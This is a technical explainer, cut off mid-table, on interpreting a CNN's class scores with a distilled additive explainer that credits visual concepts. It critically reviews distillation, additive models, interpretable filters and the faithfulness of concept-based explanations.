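# Explaining a CNN's predictions with a distilled additive model

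## Background: image classifiers, distillation and additive models

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that turns the pixels of an image into a set of numbers, one for each class of object it can recognise. For a photograph of a bird, a well-trained CNN outputs a high number for "bird" and lower ones for everything else, with no explanation. A person who has to rely on the network may want to know how much the head, the torso and the branch behind the bird each contributed to the "bird" number. High accuracy on test images does not show this, because a network whose training photographs mostly showed birds on branches can do well by reacting to branches.

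*Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method whose output is a list of percentages. For one bird photograph, the torso contributes 47.4 percent, the head 17.8, the joint of head and torso 15.1, the joint of body and tail 10.1, the wing 7.1, and the legs and feet 2.5. These add up to 100, with nothing assigned to the branch in the photograph. Because the list of possible answers contained only body parts, the percentages don't show whether the network ignored the background.

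### From pixels to a class score

A CNN works through an image layer by layer. In a convolutional layer, each filter (a small grid of numbers that training has fixed) slides across the output of the layer before. At every position it multiplies its numbers with the values beneath it and adds up the products. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, give the result at position (i, j) as, in slightly tidied notation,

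x_ij = Σ_a Σ_c w_ac · o_(i+a)(j+c) + b

where o is the previous layer's output, w the filter's numbers and b a constant. The grid of all these results is the filter's feature map. Because the filter keeps the same w and b everywhere, a pattern that triggers it in one corner of the image triggers it in any other. A simple function, the ReLU, then sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps, usually by keeping the largest value in each small block. Filters in later layers combine the maps of earlier ones and can come to respond to something as large as a beak, though Chen and colleagues concede that a single filter usually responds to a mixture of things. The networks in their first experiment have 256 or 512 filters in the last convolutional layer.

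The final layers condense the feature maps into one score per class, the logit z_i. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Converting scores to probabilities with softmax loses information. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, give the example of two images with the scores (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10). Softmax produces the same probabilities for both because it depends only on the differences between scores.

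Chen and colleagues explain the score of one class before the softmax, written ŷ. They use the score because the probability of "bird" falls whenever the score for "aeroplane" rises, even if the "bird" score is unchanged. The choice is sensible, but one class's score doesn't show how that class ranks against the others. In Ba and Caruana's example of two images with three scores each, a score of 10 is the lowest for one image and the highest for the other. Splitting ŷ into parts therefore explains how high the "bird" score is, but not why "bird" beat the other classes.

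The gradient of the score with respect to a feature, ∂ŷ/∂x, is the rate at which the score changes when one value in a feature map changes slightly. If the gradient at some position is 2, raising the value there by 0.01 raises ŷ by about 0.02. Gradients take little computation, because one backward pass through the network yields all of them. But they are local, so a gradient of 2 does not imply that cutting the value from 5 to 0 would lower the score by 10. The network is not linear, and the slope may change on the way. For example, the gradient of a ReLU is 1 at x = 0.1 and 0 at x = −0.1, so the gradient at one point may not indicate the gradient at a nearby point.

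### Copying a model, and copying it into a readable form

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Researchers first used it to make models smaller and faster. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed that the best classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, which are impractical on devices such as hearing aids, and compressed each ensemble into a single small model. To do this, one runs unlabelled examples through the large model, records its scores, and trains the small model on those scores instead of true labels. Ba and Caruana note that a perfect copy makes the same predictions as the original, including its mistakes.

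The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They divide all scores by a "temperature" T before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme, and train the small network to match these softened values. For large T, and with the scores centred on zero, this amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' scores. Caruana's group had already been doing this, and the 2019 method does it with a single score. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened outputs. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one constant for that class, the network still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

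Hinton and colleagues treat a trained model's knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever parameters implement it. A copy can therefore have a different form from its original, which is also a reason for caution when the copy serves as an explanation. Ba and Caruana trained a network with a single hidden layer on the scores of an ensemble of nine CNNs for speech. Its error rate was 21.6 percent, about the same as the 21.9 percent of a network with three hidden layers. Similar performance is thus weak evidence that two models work the same way internally. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) states that distillation has some value in exposing the features and rules that account for a network's behaviour, but does not give deep insight into the network's internal representation.

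Attempts to copy a network into a readable model predate the term "distillation". Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network and used its outputs to build a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests that a person can follow. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, later used distillation to train a tree, aiming to make individual decisions easier to explain. Liu and colleagues fitted ordinary decision trees to a network's logits and gained roughly 1 to 5 percent in accuracy over trees of the same depth trained directly on the labels. Most of this work uses only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure and can then extract a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than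 the best known methods that learn trees from data or queries alone.

Trees have a drawback on images, however. The digit images that Liu and colleagues used consist of 784 pixel values, and a test on the brightness of a single pixel is easy to read but explains little. To be understandable, a copy of an image classifier needs meaningful inputs as well as a readable form.

### Three additive forms

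Additive models are the other common choice of readable copy. Their output is a sum, so that one can ask of each term how much it added. The simplest is the linear model with fixed weights:

f(x) = b + Σ_i w_i·x_i

Scoring systems in medicine and criminal justice have this form. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for an age between 18 and 24, subtracts one for an age of 40 or above, and has two further entries. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9 percent and a total of 2 to 73.1 percent. Anyone who reads the table can see how it scores every person. But a linear model can represent only straight-line effects, in which each additional unit of a feature counts the same as the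 last.

A generalized additive model drops that restriction and gives every feature a curve of its own:

f(x) = Σ_i h_i(x_i) + b

Here h_i may rise, level off and fall again, and a reader can still see the whole effect of feature i in one plot. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, distilled networks for tabular data into models of this kind. Such models cannot express interactions between features. If a beak counts as evidence for "bird" only when there are feathers too, no sum of a curve for beaks and a curve for feathers can reproduce that.

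One way around the limit is to let each curve act on a mixture of features, as Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, do. With enough terms such a sum can approximate any function. The product of two features, for instance, becomes a difference of two squares:

x·y = c(ax + by)² − c(ax − by)², with c = 1/(4ab)

The identity is exact, but each square depends on both x and y, so it is no longer obvious how much x added. A model written as a sum is readable only if the reader can name what each term stands for.

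The 2019 method takes another route. It keeps one term per feature and lets the weights change with the input:

f(x) = b + Σ_i α_i(x)·x_i

For any single input, this looks like a linear model, with each feature multiplied by a weight. Across inputs it is not linear, because the weight on "wing" may be large for one photograph and close to zero for the next. The model can represent interactions, since α_i can depend on all features at once. This flexibility also makes the weights harder to pin down. Suppose that two features have the values 2 and 1 and that their weighted sum has to be 6 (with b = 0). Weights of 3 and 0 work, as do 0 and 6, or 2 and 2. The first pair credits everything to the first feature, the second pair credits everything to the second, and the total gives no reason to prefer either. Fixed weights would be constrained by thousands of other examples, but when the weights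 may differ for every input, any constraint has to come from how the weight-producing function is built and trained.

### Performer, explainer and visual concepts

Chen and colleagues call the trained CNN the performer and leave it unchanged. They assemble a set of visual concepts, which are nameable properties such as "head" or "torso" that each have a detector. They then train a second network, the explainer, to output one weight per concept for each image, so that the weighted detector outputs should add up to the performer's score. They want the explanation to be semantic, with terms that people have words for instead of pixels or anonymous features. They also want it to be quantitative, with a number for each term that together account for the score, whereas a saliency map shows only which regions of the image matter. They expect the weights to vary with the image. For example, the head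 may contribute most to the score for a standing bird, and the wing may contribute more for a flying one. They also admit that the explainer is itself a black box. A person can inspect the sum, but how the explainer arrived at the weights is as opaque as the performer was.

### Explaining a finished network or building a readable one

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for training a second network to explain the first, rather than training the first to be interpretable. Interpretable networks usually need a special architecture or training objective, which limits where they can be used. They also hold that interpretability usually conflicts with the power to tell classes apart. A separate explainer does not reduce the accuracy of the performer, the network it explains. This argument is reasonable for networks already in use. It fits Chen and colleagues' first experiment less well, because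 the CNNs there had been trained with a special objective that pushes each filter towards a single body part.

Rudin takes the opposite position for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, and argues that people should use a model they can understand from the start. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet a machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. In a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the models, they found errors in the data, and fixing these helped far more than changing the algorithm. She suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain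 high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Her evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. For photographs, which have no such columns, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work for the contrary view but do not test it. Neither side's evidence therefore settled the dispute over accuracy on images.

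Rudin's other objection applies equally to images. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model in every respect would be the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. It may also give the right output for the wrong reason. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and anyone who took that rule for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race explicitly. Chen and colleagues measure how far the explainer's sum falls short of the performer's score, which addresses part of the objection, but a small shortfall doesn't show that the two models reach similar outputs for the same reasons.

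Others have objected to Rudin's position on two grounds. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* maintains that intrinsically readable models cannot capture many real problems, and cites the argument that doctors owe their patients whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* disputes that readable models explain themselves, because the reasons a person reads off a decision tree can include any number of superfluous conditions, so an algorithm still has to compute the explanation. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many models with different inner workings often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task, which supports Rudin's position when one of those models is transparent. They consider after-the-fact explanations particularly important where transparency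 by design is infeasible, but warn that these explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

Rudin herself describes a case where she thinks even a separate explanation would have helped. A medical network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some X-ray images and indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient. An explanation could have exposed this if it could identify the word. One that could only divide credit among heart, lungs and ribs would have left the word out, just as the list of bird parts leaves out the branch.

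## How one prediction is split into contributions

A single equation turns the explainer's weights into an explanation. For an image I, Chen and colleagues write

ŷ ≈ b + Σ_i α_i(I)·y_i(I)

Here ŷ is the performer's score. The concept score y_i(I) is the output of the detector for concept i, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the detector's confidence that the concept is present. The explainer produces the weight α_i(I), which applies only to image I. The product α_i·y_i is the contribution of concept i. The constant b is the same for every image, and training sets it along with the explainer's parameters.

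### One bird, term by term

In this example with invented numbers, a photograph has a "bird" score of 10 and there are only three concepts. The detectors run first and output 3 for the head, 5 for the torso and 2 for the wing. The explainer then processes the same image and outputs the weights 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the explainer's input was the performer's last feature maps, not the raw pixels. The remaining steps are to multiply each detector's output by its weight and add the products.

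| Term | Concept score | Weight | Contribution | Share of the concepts' total | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 28.6% | 24% |
| Torso | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 59.5% | 50% |
| Wing | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Constant b | | | 1.0 | | 10% |
| Residual | | | 0.6 | | 6% |

The three contributions and b add up to 9.4. The performer's score was 10, so the residual is 0.6.

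Chen and colleagues call such an explanation quantitative. Each concept receives a positive or negative amount in the same units as the score, so anyone can add up the amounts and calculate how far the total is from the score. A second network estimates these amounts, so they can be wrong even when the addition is correct.

Chen and colleagues interpret the residual as the limit of what the chosen concepts can represent, but a badly trained explainer would also leave a residual. A small residual is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights can change with every image. Suppose the only detector was for legs, and its score on this photograph was 2. A weight of 4.5 and a b of 1.0 would give exactly 10, with no residual, even if the performer had made no use of legs.

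### Why the score before the softmax

A class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores, so it is awkward to split into a sum over the parts of a bird. Suppose that "bird" scores 10 and its only rival, "aeroplane", scores 6. The softmax then gives "bird" a probability of 98.2 percent. If "aeroplane" scores 9 instead, the probability is 73.1 percent. An additive explanation of the probability would have to subtract those 25 percentage points from the contributions of the head, torso and wing, although the "bird" score has not changed. Tan and colleagues also fitted their additive copies of tabular-data classifiers to the logits.

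If the other scores stay the same, each extra point in the "bird" score multiplies the odds of "bird" against any other class by e, about 2.7, so 2.4 extra points multiply them by about 11. But the scale of the scores differs between networks, so a contribution of 2.4 in one performer is not comparable with a contribution of 2.4 in another. Tan and colleagues, for example, saw a network's logits grow more extreme than was warranted as it overfitted medical data.

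The left-hand side of the equation is a single number, so each output needs its own explainer. A wing may count for "bird" and against "cat", and one set of weights cannot express both. In the animal experiment, Chen and colleagues trained six CNNs for each network design. Each CNN separated one kind of animal from random images, so it needed only one explainer. In the face experiment, one CNN estimated 40 attributes. They trained explainers for four of these, "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young", and each explainer used the other 39 attributes as concepts.

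Two explainers that share a set of concepts could in principle also address why one class beat another. Subtracting their equations gives

ŷ_bird − ŷ_cat ≈ (b_bird − b_cat) + Σ_i (α_i,bird − α_i,cat)·y_i

Chen and colleagues do not try this. The residuals would be subtracted as well, and two errors in opposite directions would add up.

### From filters to body parts

In the bird experiment the concepts are the single filters of the last convolutional layer, and nobody wants to read a list of several hundred contributions. Chen and colleagues looked at what each filter responded to and gave it the name of a body part, once per network. The contribution of part p is then the sum over the set Ω_p of all filters with that name:

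C_p = Σ_(i in Ω_p) α_i·y_i

If the head's 2.4 comes from three filters with contributions of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the reader sees only 2.4. Grouping doesn't change the overall total, but each part's listed share depends on how the annotator names the filters. In the published bird report, the joint of head and torso has its own entry, with 15.1 percent. With the same performer and explainer, counting those filters as "head" would have raised the head's share from 17.8 to 32.9 percent, while counting them as "torso" would have raised the torso's from 47.4 to 62.5 percent.

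### What the percentages leave out

A contribution can be expressed as a percentage of the concepts' total or of the score. In the invented example, the torso accounts for 59.5 percent of the concepts' total of 8.4 and 50 percent of the score of 10. The second percentage is lower because the score also includes b and the residual.

The six percentages in the published report add up to 100 without including the constant or the residual, so "torso contributes 47.4 percent" means 47.4 percent of the amount that the explainer assigned to body parts. The list does not show how large that amount was. Two photographs could have the same six percentages even if the residual was negligible for one and half the score for the other.

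Percentages also make sense only when all contributions have the same sign. Those for body parts do, because Chen and colleagues built those explainers so that no weight can be negative, and they show the results as pie charts. In general, though, signs can be mixed. Contributions of +6, +3 and −4 add up to 5, so the shares are 120, 60 and −80 percent. If the negative term is −8.9, the total shrinks to 0.1 and the first share becomes 6,000 percent. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids such figures, but it hides which concepts raised the score and which lowered it. It is better to plot the signed amounts as bars, as Chen and colleagues do for faces, where signs are mixed.

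### Where a concept's zero lies

In one of the paper's face explanations, the goatee detector gave a negative score, meaning no goatee, but this made a positive contribution to "attractive" because the concept's weight was also negative. A concept score of −2 times a weight of −0.5 is +1.0. Absences are common among the main reasons the paper lists. For one face, the main reasons are "not blurry", "not chubby", "no gray hair" and "young".

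A positive contribution therefore does not mean that the concept is in the picture. The contribution's sign also depends on where the detector's scale has its zero. Changing the scale's unit doesn't matter, because if the scores were ten times as large, weights a tenth of the size would give the same products. Moving the zero, however, can change the sign. Suppose the average face in some collection has a goatee score of −2.5, and we measure scores from that average. The face that scored −2 now scores +0.5, because it looks slightly more goateed than average. With the same weight of −0.5, its contribution changes from +1 to −0.25, though the face, the performer and the weight are unchanged.

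In a linear model with fixed weights, the constant b can absorb a shift of c in a detector's zero, because w·(y − c) = w·y − w·c and w·c is the same for every input. With image-specific weights, the leftover term α_i(I)·c differs from image to image, so no constant can absorb it. Each contribution is measured relative to the detector's zero, so a reader who does not know what that zero stands for cannot fully interpret the contribution.

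### Why removing a concept has a different effect

Changing the image also changes the weights, so removing a wing that contributes 1.0 may not lower the score by 1.0. Suppose someone paints over the wing, the wing score drops to 0, and the explainer now outputs weights of 0.7 for the head and 0.9 for the torso. The sum becomes 1.0 + 2.1 + 4.5 = 7.6, which is 1.8 lower than before. This is the explainer's sum, and the performer's score may change by a different amount. If the performer needs either a head or a wing to recognise a bird and the image shows both, removing one of them may not lower its score.

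Chen and colleagues nevertheless use removal to check their contributions, after an adjustment. They delete all activations of the filters named for part p, record the resulting change Δy_p in the performer's score, and define the true contribution of the part as

y*_p = ŷ · Δy_p / Σ_q Δy_q

where the sum in the denominator runs over all parts. They need the rescaling because the raw changes do not have to add up to the score. If removing the head, torso and wing lowers a score of 10 by 4, 6 and 2 points, the changes total 12, and the formula reduces them to 3.3, 5.0 and 1.7. These are no longer the effects of removing anything. They also divide the whole score among the parts, whereas in the example above the explainer gave the parts 8.4 and left the rest to b and the residual. An explainer with perfectly proportioned contributions would still show an error against this standard. As a test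 of relative size the standard is reasonable, but calling it the ground truth, as Chen and colleagues do, claims too much.

### Fixed curves and image-specific weights

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), an expanded version of the earlier work on tabular data, distinguishes local from global additive explanations. A local explanation gives each feature of a single case an amount, and these amounts add up to the prediction for that case. A global explanation uses the fixed curves of a generalized additive model for all cases. Local explanations do not define such a model, because the amount for one feature may change when a different feature changes. Chen and colleagues' explanations are local in this sense, even though a single explainer produces them all.

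How much the difference matters depends on the data. Tan and colleagues trained a network on Bikeshare, a dataset of 17,000 bicycle rental records, to predict demand from 12 features such as hour and temperature. Its typical error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) was 0.38. They then split each prediction into Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among participants. Adding up the values for each case gave an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. Averaging them into one fixed curve per feature raised the error to 1.02. On a loan dataset, averaging raised the error from 1.99 to 5.10.

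Additive students distilled from the network had a slightly lower error on Bikeshare, at 0.98. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the error to 0.60, so much of the curves' error came from missing interactions between features. For example, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day.

Simple functions show where an interaction goes when every feature has to have a fixed curve. Tan and colleagues built a test function that includes the terms x_1·x_2 and |x_3|^(2|x_4|), with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. A curve for x_4 can absorb the second term's average over x_3, which is

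∫_0^1 u^(2|x_4|) du = 1 / (2|x_4| + 1)

The average of x_1·x_2 over x_2 is zero for any x_1, so the curves of x_1 and x_2 capture none of the term, and all of it ends up in the residual. In the earlier version, Tan and colleagues compared students of networks trained with and without the interactions. The mismatch between student and network was 0.07 to 0.08 without them and 0.35 with them. The mismatch reveals the student's failure, and its size gives a rough idea of how much interaction there is.

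Image-specific weights can represent x_1·x_2 exactly in several ways. Setting α_1 = x_2 and α_2 = 0 credits everything to the first feature, setting α_1 = 0 and α_2 = x_1 credits everything to the second, and averaging the two settings splits the credit equally. For x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.8, the product is 0.4, and the two contributions are 0.4 and 0, 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.2. The residual is zero in all three cases. Because the weights absorb the interaction, a reader can't detect it from a single explanation.

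Tan and colleagues describe several rules for dividing a joint effect. The main effect leaves out interactions, the total effect counts each interaction in full for every feature involved, and Shapley values split it equally among those features. Tan and colleagues consider all such allocations valid and see no way to measure which is better. These rules are known in advance, but the explainer follows no stated rule, and how it divides a joint effect depends on how Chen and colleagues trained it.

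Fixed curves have their own problems when features are correlated. Bikeshare records both the temperature and the "feeling" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals when the actual temperature was between 15 and 18, then retrained the network. A bump appeared in the curves of both features, although the change depended on only one. Heads and torsos also appear together in most photographs of birds, so any division of credit between them is similarly doubtful.

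In return, fixed curves show a pattern that holds across cases. In a user study with 50 participants, Tan and colleagues showed some participants curves for Bikeshare and others a decision tree. Of those who saw the curves, 75 percent described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, while nobody who saw the tree did. To find such a pattern from lists of contributions, a reader would have to compare the lists for many photographs.

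### Testing whether a sum fits

Whether fixed curves would suffice is something one can measure. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two inputs, x and x′, swaps the value of feature i between them, and compares the model's output at all four points:

Q_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i from x′) − f(x′ with feature i from x) + f(x′)

Suppose beak and feathers both have the value 1 in x and 0 in x′. For the additive function 3·beak + 3·feathers, Q is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. For the product 6·beak·feathers, Q is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. Di Cecco proves that if the features can take any combination of values, a function is a sum of one-feature curves exactly when Q_i is zero for every feature and every pair of inputs. The test also works for ReLU networks, even though they are piecewise linear and the second derivatives that would normally reveal an interaction are zero almost everywhere.

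Di Cecco applied the test to a network that predicts house prices in California, and added a penalty on Q to its training. A light penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Di Cecco also plotted the effect of each feature with all others held at their average. The plots for median income and house age kept their shape at every penalty strength, but those for latitude and longitude kept changing until almost no interaction was left. Without the penalty, a plot of latitude alone depends partly on the values chosen for the other features.

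For tabular data, this means that one curve per feature is a fair summary where Q is close to zero. A similar test seems possible for the bird experiment, because the filters feed directly into the performer's final layers. One could swap a single filter's feature map between two photographs and run those layers on all four combinations of that map with the remaining maps. If the result were near zero across many pairs, the filter's effect would not depend on the other filters, and a fixed curve could replace its image-specific weight. A large value would mean that the filter's contribution applies only alongside the other filters in that image, and the test would not show how to divide the joint effect among them. However, the swap might place one bird's wing where the other bird has its head, a combination absent from the performer's training data. The test has no direct equivalent for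 faces, because the attribute scores are outputs alongside "attractive" and do not feed into it. Di Cecco's experiments cover only small networks on tables with at most 13 features.

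## Where the visual concepts come from

The additive equation takes concept scores as inputs. Chen and colleagues let the user choose the concepts and either use existing detectors or train new ones. They needed no separate detectors in their two experiments because the performer already produced the scores. The scores came from the filters of its last convolutional layer for animals and from its other outputs for faces.

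### Filters that each respond to one body part

An ordinary filter in a late layer may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, so no single name fits it. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (CVPR 2018), Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained each filter to respond to one part by adding a loss for each filter to the usual classification loss. This training needed no labels for body parts.

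The feature map of a filter is a grid of n × n activations. Zhang and colleagues compare it with n² + 1 templates of the same size. For every position μ, one template describes how the map should look if the part is there:

T_μ[i, j] = τ · max(1 − β·d/n, −1)

Here d is the total number of horizontal and vertical steps from [i, j] to μ, τ is a small positive constant, and β is 4. On a 12 × 12 map, the template is τ at its centre, 2τ/3 one step away, τ/3 two steps away, 0 three steps away, and negative beyond that. The remaining template is −τ everywhere and represents an image without the part.

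To measure how well a map x fits a template T, one multiplies the two grids value by value and adds up the products. The exponential of that sum, divided by a normalising constant, gives the likelihood p(x|T). The loss for filter f is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss_f = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) · log[p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a map matches. Lowering this loss therefore reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and where in the image the part is. A filter that responds to both eyes of an animal leaves the part's location uncertain, so the left and right eyes may end up with different filters. The reasoning is that a shape that recurs all over an object is probably a texture.

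During training, the algorithm assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. The loss pulls the filter's feature map towards the template centred on its strongest activation for images of that category, and towards the "no part" template for all other images.

A mask then cleans up the map. The network finds the strongest activation, multiplies the map by the template centred there and sets negative values to zero. On the 12 × 12 map, this removes everything three or more steps from the peak. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, explains that the mask stays in place at test time. It also applies to images without the animal, because the network has no class label to go by. Any filter that responds will therefore show one compact spot, even on a photograph of a car. Some of the tidiness of these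 maps comes from the mask rather than from what the filter has learned.

Chen and colleagues add up a filter's masked activations over all positions to get its concept score:

y_i = Σ_(h,w) x_hwi

This score is never negative, and zero means that the filter did not respond. This makes a zero easier to interpret than one from a face-attribute detector.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the filters match real body parts. They projected the strongest 0.5 percent of each filter's activations onto the image and compared the region with hand-drawn outlines of parts, counting a match if the overlap was more than 0.2 of the two regions' combined area. On bird photographs, the average filter in an ordinary VGG-16, a standard CNN design, matched its best-fitting part in 51.9 percent of the images that showed the part. With the new loss and mask, the figure was 81.8 percent. In VGG-S, a related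 design, it rose from 25.1 to 52.6 percent. The improvement is large, but a filter named "head" could still be responding to something else in about a fifth of the photographs, or in nearly half for VGG-S.

The test is also lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share slightly more than a third of their area. Zhang and colleagues merged wings and neck with the torso, so the result cannot confirm that a "wing" filter responds to wings, even though the bird report in the 2019 paper lists the wing separately.

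Making filters readable, so that they could serve as concepts, reduced accuracy in the setting that Chen and colleagues later used for their performers, where each CNN separates one kind of animal from other images. For VGG-16 on the Pascal VOC animals, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 95.4 percent. When one network had to tell six animals apart, however, it rose from 89.7 to 91.6 percent.

### Naming the filters

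The training uses no part names, so Chen and colleagues had to add them afterwards by looking at where each filter's activations fell on the images. AlexNet has 256 filters and each of the three VGG designs has 512. Naming every filter in all 24 animal networks would therefore take 10,752 decisions, after which no photograph needs annotation.

Some filters are hard to name because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a learned part may be only a fragment of a named part, or the joint between two. This is why the bird report has entries such as "joint of head and torso".

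A filter's name can also be wrong. The loss favours a compact response that occurs with the target animal and not elsewhere, but it doesn't require the response to lie on the animal. Zhang and colleagues cropped their positive training images to the animal, which removes most of the background. But a piece of branch under a bird's feet could remain in the crop, and a person might well name the filter that responds to it "legs and feet".

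Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks, a widely used design with skip connections, which they said was to keep the study simple. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The seventh feature map after the block is then the sum of the seventh filter's output and the seventh map before the block. Such a map mixes patterns from several filters, so a loss that shapes one filter at a time has no single pattern to target. The 2019 extension also leaves out residual networks, and Chen and colleagues do the same for the reason Zhang and colleagues gave. Their animal experiment therefore covers only designs without skip connections.

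### Face attributes that explain another attribute

Chen and colleagues trained the face experiment's performer, a VGG-16, on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with attribute labels. Each output learned from the labels for one attribute, so its name was known before training, and the experiment needs no special filters. The researchers chose the four target attributes on the grounds that local attributes can describe a global one, but not the reverse.

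The 39 concepts for each target still include the other three global attributes, so "male" is used to explain "heavy makeup" and vice versa. Since these outputs do not feed into one another, a contribution of "heavy makeup" to "male" reflects an association between the two outputs and cannot be a step in the performer's computation.

### What happens to a cause that is not on the list

If the performer relies on something for which there is no concept, the effect may show up in the residual or be attributed to another concept. Suppose that a "bird" score is twice the head score, plus 3 whenever there is a branch. For a head score of 3, the performer outputs 9 with a branch and 6 without. An additive model with "head" as its only concept, a fixed weight of 2 and b = 0 leaves a residual of 3 whenever there is a branch, so a reader can at least see that something is missing. But the explainer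 receives the performer's feature maps, which may contain traces of the branch. It can therefore output a weight of 3 for photographs with a branch and 2 for the others. The residual is then zero in both cases, and the branch's 3 points appear as a contribution of the head.

Any concept with a non-zero score can be credited with the effect of a missing cause when the weights are image-specific, whereas fixed weights limit this to concepts that tend to occur together with that cause. In the face experiment, for instance, none of the 39 attributes describes the lighting. If lighting affects the "attractive" score, its effect may be left in the residual or credited to "pale skin" or even to an attribute unrelated to light.

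In the animal experiment, every filter in the last convolutional layer is a concept. The score depends on the image only through that layer, so the concepts cover everything in the image that affects the score. A cause can be lost only when a person names its filter after a body part.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the list's length on faces. They drew random subsets of the attributes, trained explainers on subsets of different sizes and measured two things. One was the drop in classification accuracy from performer to explainer. The other was the relative deviation, which is the absolute residual divided by the range of the performer's scores over all images:

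|ŷ − y| / (max ŷ − min ŷ)

If the scores range from −10 to 10, a residual of 1 is a relative deviation of 5 percent. The influence of the prior weights was also reduced for longer concept lists, to keep the comparison fair. Using more concepts left less of the CNN's score unexplained.

This supports the advice to include all relevant concepts, but it is weak evidence that the performer uses the added concepts, because each one also gives the explainer another term to adjust. Replacing the attribute scores with meaningless numbers would help separate the two effects, and later work on a related kind of model made this comparison.

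### Good predictions from meaningless concepts

A concept bottleneck model first computes concept scores from an image and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The post-hoc version keeps the feature layers of a trained network fixed and adds two small parts. A concept projection turns the network's activations into concept scores, and a new classifier turns the scores into a class. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether those scores measure the concepts they are named after. It calls a projection faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images of the task. Faithfulness usually refers instead to whether an explanation reflects the network's computation.

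They first explain why accurate classification proves little. A network may have hundreds of activations per image, but these usually vary in far fewer independent ways. In the simplest case, all activation vectors a have the form a = U·z, where z has only m entries. Now let the "concepts" be K random mixtures of the activations, c = P·a, with K at least m. Then c = (PU)·z, and because a random matrix PU almost surely has full rank, one can solve for z:

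z = (PU)⁺·c

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. From z follow the original activations, and from those the original prediction. If m is 2 and the random concepts are z_1 + 2z_2 and 3z_1 − z_2, for example, scores of 4 and 5 can only mean z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 1. The classifier loses nothing, although neither concept has a meaning.

If the activations lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, a theorem on random projections gives a similar result. The number of projections needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The result assumes that the activations stay close to such a surface, and recovering them may take a more flexible classifier.

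Schmalwasser and colleagues tried it on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), and Elements (artificial images of coloured, textured shapes). With more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

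### How a concept score departs from its name

Images in Elements have known concepts, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could check the scores directly. They also replaced the learned classifier, which can compensate for wrong scores, with the correct, fixed rule from concepts to classes. Under this rule, a "red striped square" must score as red, striped and square.

| Training of the concept scores | Correct concepts on the task | Accuracy with learned classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
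|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
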